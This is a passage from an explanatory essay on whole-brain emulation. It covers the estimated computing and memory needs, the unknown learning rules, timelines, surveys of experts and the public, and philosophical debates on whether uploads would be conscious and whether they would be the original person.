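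### Why Carlsmith's estimate is so much lower

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. That is about 1/14,000 of the figure above.

Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith mostly counts operations per spike, and a typical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. The formula above updates the same synapse 10,000 times per second, even though nothing new happens in nearly all of those steps.

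He also asks the easier question of how much computing power a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. Such a machine need not emulate anyone, whereas an upload has to reproduce one person's brain, including any features an engineer would consider wasteful.

An emulation can achieve the first saving by updating synapses only when spikes arrive. A synapse's state follows a known curve between spikes, so the program can calculate that state when needed. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each update takes 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The detailed neurons then account for most of the total, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still 300 times Carlsmith's figure. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the program must also keep track of a vast number of separate events.

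### Why memory may determine the number of chips

The program has to store every synapse, whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses would take about 34,000 H100s. Schons's range of 1 to 3 petabytes implies roughly 12,500 to 37,500 chips, and he suggests 20,000. Rounding off the stored numbers could save memory. Deleting the weakest synapses would save more, but nobody has shown that a person would survive it unchanged. Simulating learning would take more memory, because the program would also have to record each synapse's recent activity.

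If the program updates every synapse at every step, moving the data is even harder than storing it. The program would have to read 27 exabytes per second, about as much as nine million H100s could deliver. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of this traffic, so storage becomes the main limit.

A supercomputer run in China shows that arithmetic is only a small part of the work of simulating a brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computing nodes. The simulation sustained 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the nodes' theoretical peak. Messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, while the network works efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes.

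Feng and colleagues saved memory by regenerating many synapses whenever the program needed them. This works when software generates the wiring from statistical rules, because the same rules and starting number always produce the same synapse. No such rules reproduce a particular person's wiring, and synapses must retain the changes made by learning, so an upload would have to store much of what their simulation could recalculate.

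### Running speed and price

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The wider range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 5,600 of them could hold as much data as 20,000 H100s, though each costs more to rent.

An upload on this hardware could probably run at up to about five times living speed. Each of the 20,000 chips would hold 4.3 million neurons and, at roughly 130 trillion operations per second, would take about 11 microseconds to update them. Each step can take 100 microseconds at living speed but only 20 at five times that speed, which leaves about nine for synapses and communication. At ten times living speed, each step can take only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

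Small circuits can run faster. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a model of about 77,000 simple neurons at 22.7 times biological speed, using four chips that keep all their data beside the processors. The fivefold limit therefore applies to a particular design, and engineers could raise it by using simpler neurons or spreading each upload over more chips.

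Spreading a simulation over more chips can slow it down. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips to eight, their model slowed to at most 15.6 times as fast as the living circuit, because the chips spent more time communicating. The circuit has about 300 million synapses, so a human brain stored the same way would need over two million of these chips.

At Moravec's speed of 1,000 times that of a living brain, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. A message between neighbouring nodes on the Chinese supercomputer takes about one microsecond. The chips would not have to exchange messages at every step, because real nerve signals also take time to arrive, but a thousandfold speed would still need a very different machine. The Fudan group's human-scale simulation ran far slower than a living brain.

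### Which inputs matter most

Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, allows 1 to 100 kilobytes for each neuron and its synapses, or 86 terabytes to 8.6 petabytes for a human brain. The table lists this range with other inputs that could greatly change the estimates.

| Input | Range | Effect for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel width | 10 to 20 nanometres | eightfold difference in imaging time and data |
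| Cost of tracing a neuron | $400 to 1 cent | $34 trillion to under $1 billion |
| Number of synapses | 100 to 1,000 trillion | tenfold difference in memory |
| Memory per neuron, with its synapses | 1 to 100 kilobytes | about 1,000 to 100,000 H100s |
| Compartments per neuron | one to several hundred | over a hundredfold difference in work per neuron |

The computing power needed to run a human brain depends more on the level of biological detail required than on anything else. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on that level. An upload needs one large data centre if point neurons are enough, but no foreseeable computer could run a model that has to follow individual molecules. Experiments on small animals could narrow this range long before anyone scans a human, by showing how much detail researchers can leave out before the model stops behaving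 like the animal.

### Finding the update rules

Decades of experiments support the equations for a neuron's activity over a few milliseconds. Researchers know much less about how that activity changes the brain over hours and weeks. Some changes to synapses take minutes, while neurons can take days or weeks to grow new branches.

One common rule for synapses depends on the order in which two neurons fire. Let s be the time by which the sending neuron fires before the receiving one. The change in the synapse's strength, Δw, is:

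Δw = A e^(−s/τ) if s is positive

Δw = −B e^(s/τ) if s is negative

A and B set the size of the change, and τ, some tens of milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades as the time between the two spikes grows. The synapse strengthens when its signal could have helped to make the next neuron fire, and weakens otherwise. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this simple rule fails to predict what happens when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts. More elaborate rules fit more laboratory results, but a rule that fits a stimulation experiment may not work through an ordinary day of thinking.

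In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so a scan might recover how strong each synapse was at death. Even a better scan could not show how that synapse would have changed the following week. Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers cannot scan it again after it has learned something.

Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a controlled way, preserve them at different times and measure what changed. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion, more than the microscopes in the optimistic expansion scenario. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what it would take to work out the rules, or whether neurons learn in a dish as they do in a head. Most of this money would have to be spent only once, because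 people share most of their molecular machinery, though genetic differences might require adjustments for each person.

The finished model would still need to be fitted to the individual. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* leaves this step out of its hardware estimates because there are too few benchmarks. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes detailed spiking models as poorly suited to being fitted repeatedly to one subject, since every attempt requires another computationally intensive run.

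Errors in the update rules could change the person while leaving the upload able to converse normally. Some sedatives let a patient talk during an operation but not remember it. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep alter mood or learning without changing most of the brain's wiring. An upload with slightly wrong rules might greet its family normally, then over the following months become unusually fearful, lose old skills or stop caring about things that mattered to the original.

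Small errors could also accumulate. If a faulty rule made synapses 0.1 per cent stronger every hour and nothing corrected it, their strength would double in a month. Living brains have processes that counteract such growth, and the emulation would have to reproduce those too. Testers would have to run the upload for a long time to look for slow drift. A subjective year at five times the speed of a living brain would take 73 days and cost about $70 million at the prices above. The upload might also be a person, who would have to live through whatever the faulty rules caused.

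### Timelines, and whether human-level AI comes first

In Asimov Press, Schons optimistically estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both dates depend on somebody first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He allows that both projects could cost ten times more, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date to the end of the century.

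These dates are for emulating a generic human brain, built from data on many individuals. Schons does not expect the first emulations to preserve anybody's personality or memories, and he gives no date for one that would. An upload in the sense used here would probably take longer.

Anyone who expects human-level AI before the late 2040s should expect it to arrive before the first upload. AI developers can train and test a new system without waiting for tissue to set or neurons to mature, and they have far more money than the few hundred people working on emulation. They can also use any design that performs well, whereas an emulation team needs the scan, the neuron models and the update rules all to be right.

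Advanced AI would speed up emulation, most obviously by tracing neurons and choosing which experiments to run. Schons doubts that the whole process would speed up as much, because much of it involves handling tissue, where chemical reactions limit the pace. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they learn. A careful team would also want to emulate several mice, and check that the models learned as the mice did, before destroying a human brain. If thousands of microscopes were ready and everything worked the first time, the remaining steps might take six months. A year or more seems more likely even with very capable AI, and without it the work could take decades.

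Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for a long time, or if governments halted it while neuroscience continued. Extra money for emulation could buy microscopes and chips, whose costs engineers can already estimate, but finding the update rules might still take many rounds of slow experiments.

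## Surveys of experts and of the public

Surveys can show what people believe about uploading and whether they would accept it, but not whether it works. A neuroscientist who gives a 40 per cent chance of reading memories from a preserved brain has seen the same experiments as everybody else, and nobody has yet run one that would settle the question. Specialists' opinions are still useful because they know of obstacles that outsiders would miss. But survey results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the questions.

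### Neuroscientists on memory and emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three came from a list of researchers who study engrams, the physical traces of memories. The other 279 had contributed to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

Respondents imagined a laboratory animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions by the method that McIntyre and Fahy tested on rabbits and pigs. They estimated the probability that it would keep enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median estimate was 41 per cent, but this wasn't a typical answer, because the estimates clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent.

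Respondents also estimated the probability that somebody could in theory build an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40 per cent if modellers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells. The lower figure applies to people who are already in storage.

The first two medians are almost equal, which is odd because an emulation would need far more of the animal's memories than decoding a few of them would. A respondent who thinks preservation keeps either everything or nothing could consistently give the same answer to both questions. Otherwise, the match suggests that respondents reported a general impression rather than working out each probability.

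Most respondents (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses. Yet only 45.6 per cent agreed that someone could, even in theory, read a specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules. Many thought this would also require recordings of brain activity or information about the animal's experiences. A majority also thought it would require identifying at least some individual biomolecules, most of which electron microscopes don't reveal.

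Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when the first worm, mouse and human would be emulated. For each, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident it would have happened, and the table shows the medians.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
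| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The survey's middle date for emulating a human is more than 70 years later than Schons's optimistic, cost-based estimate. But Schons meant a generic human brain, whereas the survey meant an emulation whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. Respondents also had to round to the nearest year on a fixed list, which jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

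Only 7.3 per cent of the conference group and 12.1 per cent of the engram researchers responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to reply, but the medians could still have been very different if everyone had responded. The engram researchers were less optimistic about decoding memories, with a median of 30 per cent against 50 per cent for the others. A real difference would be bad news for uploading, but with so few engram researchers it could easily be due to chance.

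### Physicians and people who preserve brains

The same three researchers put a related question to 334 American physicians in October 2025 (*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They described an elderly patient whom a team preserves within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Images and biopsies show that the patient's brain is intact down to its synapses. The physicians estimated the probability that a significant amount of the information behind the patient's memory and personality survived, "such that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". The median estimate was 25.5 per cent.

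The scenario assumes excellent preservation, which many real patients would not get. It also combines two questions, so a physician who thought that the information survived but that revival was impossible had no clear way to answer. The question covers revival by any method, so it bears on uploading only indirectly. When the physicians rated how plausible some form of revival was, 47.0 per cent called it implausible and 27.9 per cent plausible.

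Physicians are perhaps more important here for controlling access to preservation than for judging what a synapse stores. Delay after the heart stops damages the brain, so preservation would ideally start before then. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues believe no country permits this. For a patient who had chosen assisted dying and was already unconscious, 44.3 per cent of the physicians would legalise starting before the heart stops and 28.8 per cent would not.

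Gizmodo points out that all three authors work in cryonics, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. The medians for the specialties all fell between roughly 20 and 30 per cent, and the groups were too small to compare reliably, although Gizmodo's headline calls neurosurgeons unusually optimistic. Physicians who knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates. Learning about it may have persuaded them, or people who already liked the idea may have read more about it.

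*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work in preservation, out of 46 invited. Respondents had to assume that the preservation organisations survived and that any technology that could ever become practical had been given time to develop. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive "any people who were preserved in 2025 and earlier", which would require only one success among the several hundred people now in storage. They gave 53 per cent to rebuilding the brain with molecular machines and 23 per cent to a less thorough form of cell repair.

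The figures of 25.5, 40 and 62 per cent are answers to three different questions, so they do not show that confidence rises among people closer to the field. The physicians judged the revival of one well-preserved patient, the neuroscientists judged the emulation of an ideally preserved animal, and the practitioners judged whether anybody at all could be revived. The practitioners are probably more optimistic, since they chose this work and some of them earn a living from it, but the gap between these figures does not measure by how much.

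When the 22 practitioners also considered emulation "as a revival option for yourself", 73 per cent at least leaned towards the view that it would be real revival, with their experience continuing, and 23 per cent leaned the other way. Those with no interest in preservation had to answer as somebody they knew who had signed up for it. The possible answers did not cover whether respondents wanted to be emulated. McKenzie and colleagues note that a person who expects to *be* the upload has more reason to fear waking on a computer that somebody hostile controls.

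Other groups are less sure that they would survive uploading. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced with a digital emulation dies, and about 27 per cent favoured the view that the person survives.

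### Experts on digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, a definition that includes both conscious AI and conscious emulations.

The respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, with a median probability of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine learning systems such as language models. But they thought the first digital minds were more likely to come from machine learning, with a median of 50 per cent, than from brain simulation, at 15 per cent. The median for digital minds never being created was 20 per cent.

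Their reasons were mostly practical, such as the heavy investment in machine learning and the disappointing record of the Human Brain Project.

The 15 per cent is the chance that conscious uploads will come before other conscious AI, not the chance that they will ever exist. A respondent certain of uploads by 2100 could still answer zero if they expected conscious AI by 2050. The category also included emulated animals, so the chance that a human upload comes first must be lower. The 88 per cent concerns whether a brain simulation could be conscious, not whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned.

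Caviola and Saad also collected forecasts about how quickly digital minds would multiply and whether the public would support their rights. For these questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine learning system created by 2040, so the answers don't carry over to a society of uploads.

### Selection, anchoring and unfamiliar questions

Selection bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Caviola and Saad recruited many of their respondents through research groups on digital minds, and they warn that people who consider such minds plausible or important are probably over-represented. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

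Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer closer to a number the questioner has supplied. A neuroscientist who has never thought about when somebody will emulate a mouse may treat a list of years from 2025 to 2200 as a hint about what is reasonable, and choose a year near the middle. Researchers could test for this by giving half the respondents a different list. Earlier questions can similarly influence answers to later ones, and the physicians' survey did not vary their order.

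Unfamiliar questions make both problems worse, because many people have to invent an opinion on the spot. Caviola and Saad asked about the same probability twice. The median estimate that digital minds would ever exist was 73 per cent, which implies a 27 per cent chance that they never would, but when a later question asked for that chance, the median was 20 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents contradicted themselves by five percentage points or more. One said that thinking about emulation had made them more confident that digital minds were possible, so asking about emulation earlier might have raised the first estimate.

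The neuroscientists also seem to have misjudged their colleagues. Their own estimates for decoding memories correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about what others would answer, even though the profession was split. In written comments, some called their answers "wild speculation". I trust these surveys to show that experts disagree and that few rule emulation out, but not to distinguish a 40 per cent chance from a 25 per cent one.

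### Who approves of uploading

Most research on public attitudes to mind uploading comes from a group led by the psychologist Michael Laakasuo. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 native English speakers on Prolific, a website that pays study participants, read a short science fiction story. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one at a time and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

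Participants rated nine statements about the scientist's decision, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. The average for the whole sample works out at about 4.2, close to the midpoint of 4. People who felt that their lives mattered in the universe approved somewhat less, but this accounted for under 4 per cent of the variation in approval.

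Kaj_Sotala (2018), in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, summarises four earlier studies by the same group, with 952 participants. Older people, people who valued purity and those more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn uploading. Science fiction fans and people who feared death were more favourable, and a later study found the same of people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. Religious Americans were less approving, but the group found no such effect in Finland.

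If approval predicts who volunteers, the first uploads might be less religious than the general population and more willing to manipulate people. But that link is far from certain, because the participants judged a fictional scientist, and someone can defend his right to upload himself without wanting to do the same. The story also guarantees that he wakes up, which a real volunteer would doubt. And because he acts alone and by choice, the ratings don't show how people would react to a government that uploaded its citizens to save resources.

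### The experience machine

Some experiments come closer to testing whether people would live in a simulation. They are based on a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, scientists offer to put you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to write a great novel or make a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe that they are real. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He concluded that we care not only about how our lives feel from the inside but also about actually doing things and being a certain kind of person.

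In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) tested Nozick's scenario, and 84 per cent of participants said they would not connect to the machine. But refusing also means keeping the life one already has, and people often prefer what they are used to, a tendency known as status quo bias. Their refusal might therefore have little to do with a preference for reality.

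In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked whether people would leave a simulation, instead of whether they would enter one. He told small groups of American students to imagine that their whole life so far had been a simulation they had been plugged into by mistake. They could go back to reality, or stay and forget the conversation. Of those given no details about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. The share was 87 per cent among those told they would wake up as a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

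Attachment to a familiar life explains the answers better than a desire only for contact with reality or only for pleasure. Nearly everybody would have left, even for prison, if contact with reality were all they cared about, and a concern only for pleasure should have led more of them to accept the offer of Monaco. A student who leaves the simulation loses every friend and relative they remember, so some may have stayed out of love for those people rather than from habit.

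Weijers tried to remove this bias by having participants choose for a stranger who had already spent about half of their life in the machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Deciding for somebody else introduces other distortions, since people may be more protective of a stranger's comfort than of their own. Still, the original 84 per cent refusal rate clearly depends a good deal on whether the person starts inside or outside the machine.

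Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, uploads could know that their world was simulated, share it with other real people and do work that mattered outside it, so someone who refused the machine might accept uploading. But the machine leaves the body alive, and a person who dislikes it can leave. Destructive scanning is irreversible, which might put off some people who would try the machine.

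The reversed question is more relevant to people who are already uploaded. If De Brigard's result carries over, many of them would choose to stay even if they would never have agreed to enter. So if a host polled contented residents and most wanted to remain, that would be weak evidence that they had ever wanted to come.

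## Philosophical arguments on consciousness, identity and consent

Many of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed thought that uploading kills the person. Someone who holds that view can still think the upload would be conscious, because it might be a different person. A summary of the debate on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website therefore treats consciousness and survival as separate issues. A separate, practical question is what anyone may do to people and emulations while both issues remain unresolved.

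An upload is conscious if there is something it is like to be that upload, such as how a burn feels or coffee smells to it. Tests of an upload's activity and behaviour can't show this directly, because it might pass them all without feeling anything. We therefore have to rely on philosophical arguments to judge whether uploads are conscious.

### Functionalism and gradual replacement

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of its causal role. Injury causes it, and it causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* contrasts this view with behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs. A machine that looked up every reply in a gigantic table might satisfy a behaviourist, but a functionalist would also ask whether its internal states caused one another in the right way. Whole-brain emulation aims to copy those internal causal relations.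 If functionalism is true of experience, and the emulation copies the brain at the right level of detail, the upload is conscious.

Block doubted that functionalism is true of experience. He imagined the people of China each acting as one neuron for an hour, following simple instructions by radio, so that together they controlled an artificial body. A functionalist seems committed to saying that this arrangement could feel pain, in addition to anything the individual people felt. Most readers find that absurd, but anyone who didn't already know about brains would also doubt that a lump of tissue could feel pain when its individual cells feel nothing.

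Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reaches the functionalist's conclusion about uploads without assuming that a feeling is nothing more than a role. His argument resembles Moravec's story of the robot surgeon, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A chip could replace one neuron and affect the neighbouring neurons exactly as the original did.
2. A surgeon could repeat this until no neurons remained, and the patient's behaviour would never change, because every remaining part would keep receiving the same signals.
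3. Along the way, the patient's consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as it was.
4. It would not vanish suddenly, because a single neuron can't make the difference between full consciousness and none.
5. It would not fade, because halfway through the patient would have dim or missing experiences while insisting that colours looked as bright as ever.
6. So it would stay, and the patient with a brain made of chips would be conscious.
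7. Any other system with the same functional organisation would be conscious too, including an upload made from a sliced brain.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. They have brain damage, whereas every part of the half-replaced patient works normally. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so mistaken.

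A critic can reply that the patient would report bright colours whether or not they had faded, because the surgeon has taken care not to disturb the mechanisms that produce the patient's words. This reply seems right, so the argument does not rule out fading. It does show, however, that anyone who believes in fading must accept that a person's considered judgements about their own mind could become completely detached from the truth without any fault in their reasoning.

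Chalmers used a related case in 1995. Suppose that brain tissue and a chip did produce different experiences, so that a tomato looked red when the tissue was in use and blue when the chip was. A patient who could switch between the two, like Moravec's, could change the tomato's apparent color back and forth and never notice.

### Searle and the simulated storm

*Can Computers Think* describes strong AI, the philosopher John Searle's name for a view he spent much of his career attacking. On this view, the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer. Searle argues that this view implies that a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program.

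Searle argued that running a program is not enough, on its own, to produce a mind. His premises are that a program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols, that minds have contents, since a thought is about something, and that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough to give the symbols content. To support the third premise, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese.

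The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room covers conversation, whereas an emulation would reproduce the brain behind it. Searle anticipated this objection in 1980. He imagined the man operating water pipes and valves arranged like the synapses of a Chinese speaker, and argued that there was still no understanding in the room. Critics answered that the man is only one component, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. This dispute rests on the same intuition as Block's example, and people who don't share that intuition have little reason to change their minds.

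Searle argued that simulating a brain would not by itself produce a mind, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. He thought brains cause minds through particular causal powers that a simulation lacks. But a simulated calculator does add, so the disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Searle never identified the causal powers that would settle it.

### Integrated information theory

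The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a whole. He calls the amount of this constraint Φ (phi). Roughly, one finds Φ by cutting the system where a cut does the least damage and measuring how much less its present state then determines about its past and future states.

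If two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position, their present state completely determines their next state. Replacing the signal from A to B with a coin toss makes B's next position unpredictable, a loss of one bit. Cutting the signal from B to A loses the same amount, so even the least damaging cut loses information. If signals ran only from A to B, a cut in the other direction would lose nothing, and Φ, which measures the loss from the least damaging cut, would be zero. Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. Even a system of 100 parts can be divided in two in about 6 × 10^29 ways.

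Tononi and his colleagues argue that a conventional computer would not be conscious even if it ran a perfect emulation of a brain. In their theory, Φ, the measure of consciousness, depends on the physical causes in the hardware, and a program has no causal powers beyond those of the circuits that run it. A neuron acts directly on thousands of others, while a transistor in a processor responds to only a few. A clock times the processor's operations, and the numbers that represent a simulated neuron sit in memory until the processor fetches them. Measured by Φ, the computer divides into many small, weakly integrated pieces, whatever program it runs.

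The objection is to conventional computers, not silicon itself. Chips wired like neurons could have a high Φ, so Tononi could agree with Chalmers about the patient whose surgeon replaces each neuron with a chip. He would reject step 7. On his theory, if the surgeon then moved the same organisation onto a data centre's shared processors, the patient's experience would disappear, though the patient would go on describing it. Anyone who takes the theory seriously should care a great deal about which hardware a host uses, since a rack of AI chips and a purpose-built artificial brain could produce the same conversation.

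In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that, under integrated information theory, a large, simple grid of logic gates doing nothing anyone would call intelligent could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, an implication that many critics regard as a refutation of the theory. Experiments on the theory have compared patterns of activity in human brains, so they don't establish whether a computer lacks experience.

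### Living bodies and Mandelbaum's dilemma

Some philosophers think that a mind needs a body because thinking partly consists of moving around and handling things. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) considers this a minor obstacle to uploading, since anyone able to copy a brain could surely also supply inputs, movements and objects to interact with.

A stronger view is that feeling comes from the work of staying alive. Living cells must constantly maintain themselves, and on this view, hunger, fear and mood arise from the brain's regulation of a body that could die. A simulated body would not produce feeling, because a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. Paralysed patients on ventilators and people with artificial hearts remain conscious, which suggests that much of the body is not needed for consciousness, but these cases do not refute the view because the patients' neurons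 are still living cells. The best argument against it is again gradual replacement, which has the same weakness at step 5.

Mandelbaum asks which theories of consciousness would allow a conscious upload. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. According to global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and planning. Both define consciousness by what a state does, so an upload could be conscious. Block supports what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory, according to which consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of the brain.

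Block draws partly on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then picks out any one row, they can name three or four of its letters. Without the signal, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few, so experience must be more than availability for report. A workspace theorist can answer that each letter was available until the signal came, because any row could have been chosen. Alternatively, people may see a blur of letter-like shapes and fill in the details only for the row they attend to.

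Mandelbaum argues for taking seriously the theory that consciousness requires our biology, though he doesn't claim it is true. He bases his case largely on neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can change how a neuron fires or silence an entire circuit. A wiring diagram omits them, although drugs that act on them can quickly change how a person feels. He argues that either consciousness requires our biology or the organisation that matters lies below the level of the neuron. In the second case, an emulation would need far more detail than its supporters hope, and it would be hopeless if it needed every molecule.

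This is a strong argument against uploading from a connectome alone, and the experiments on worms support it. It is weaker against emulation in the sense used here, which requires the model to reproduce the brain's dynamics. Such a model could include more than the wiring diagram without simulating every molecule. For example, it could represent the level of serotonin around each synapse as an additional variable.

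Mandelbaum adds that an upload without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and that without desires it might have no beliefs either. Its makers would then own a giant calculator that they didn't know how to motivate. That could well happen with a crude copy, but an accurate emulation of a diligent accountant would still do the accounts, whether or not the states that drove it counted as desires or beliefs. This outcome is more worrying for a person considering a scan, because nobody else would notice that the upload's feelings were missing.

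Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not help much. Sandberg suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that building a human emulation and asking whether it feels conscious or is in pain would start to give "philosophically relevant information". But on every theory described above, an accurate emulation would say it was conscious, because it would reproduce whatever makes people say so. A "no" would be more informative, although it might only mean that the emulation was faulty.

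Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that human brain emulations can be conscious. An emulation that reproduces the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring seems more likely than not to be conscious, mainly because denying this requires either an unexplained power of living cells or a theory that makes grids of logic gates conscious. But it isn't likely enough for a healthy person to risk their life on it.

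### One scan and two copies

Suppose that Nora, who is dying, agrees to a destructive scan. A month after the scan, a company starts two uploads from the same file at the same moment, one in a simulated Lisbon and one in a simulated Osaka. Both are conscious, remember signing the consent form, and answer to Nora's name. What happened to Nora?

On bodily views, a person is a living human organism, or at least a particular living brain. On these views, Nora died during the procedure, and the company created two new people who mistakenly believe that they used to be her. She would have died even if the company had created only one.

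Chalmers gives an argument for this verdict that doesn't depend on a bodily view. If a harmless scanner had copied Nora and left her alive, she would not be the upload, because she would still be lying in the scanner. Destroying her brain afterwards could hardly turn the upload into her. So she would not survive a destructive scan.

Chalmers also gives an opposing argument. Suppose surgeons replaced 1 per cent of Nora's brain with equivalent circuits every month. She would surely survive the first operation, and each later one is just as small. After 100 months she would have no biological brain left, but if she survived each operation, she survived the whole replacement. Defenders of bodily views can answer that small steps sometimes add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. They could also say that parts added slowly become parts of the same body,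 in which case she would survive gradual replacement but not slicing. Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safer option.

Psychological-continuity theorists think that a person survives as long as somebody later has the right causal links to their memories, intentions and character. One upload would be Nora. Two cause a problem of logic, because identity is transitive:

If Lisbon = Nora and Nora = Osaka, then Lisbon = Osaka.

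But the uploads are two people. They are in different places, and next week one may take up the piano while the other doesn't. They can't both be Nora, and neither has a better claim to be her.

Many psychological theorists therefore add that a person survives only if there is no branching. Nora would then survive if the company started just the Lisbon copy, but not if a technician on another continent also started a second one. It seems strange that her survival could depend on an event that affects nothing in Lisbon.

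Robert Nozick accepted this sort of result in 1981. On his closest-continuer view, Nora is whichever later person continues her most closely, as long as the continuation is close enough. If the Osaka file had lost a year of memories, Nora would be the upload in Lisbon. When two copies are equally good, they tie and she is neither. If a harmless scan left her alive, she would remain the person in the scanner. A supporter of this view can also reject Chalmers's first argument, because destroying the original removes a rival and so can change who the upload is.

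Other philosophers try to treat both copies as survivors of the original. David Lewis proposed in 1976 that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the branching. When Nora said "I" before the scan, she unknowingly spoke for both. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Michael Cerullo, who accepts that identity can branch, with each copy continuing the original's consciousness. This is consistent only if being a continuation of Nora is not identity in the logician's sense. Another proposal treats a person as a pattern, like a novel with many printed copies. That removes the contradiction, but if one copy dies in agony while the other is well, it seems wrong to say that the pattern survives and nobody has been lost.

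### Parfit on what matters

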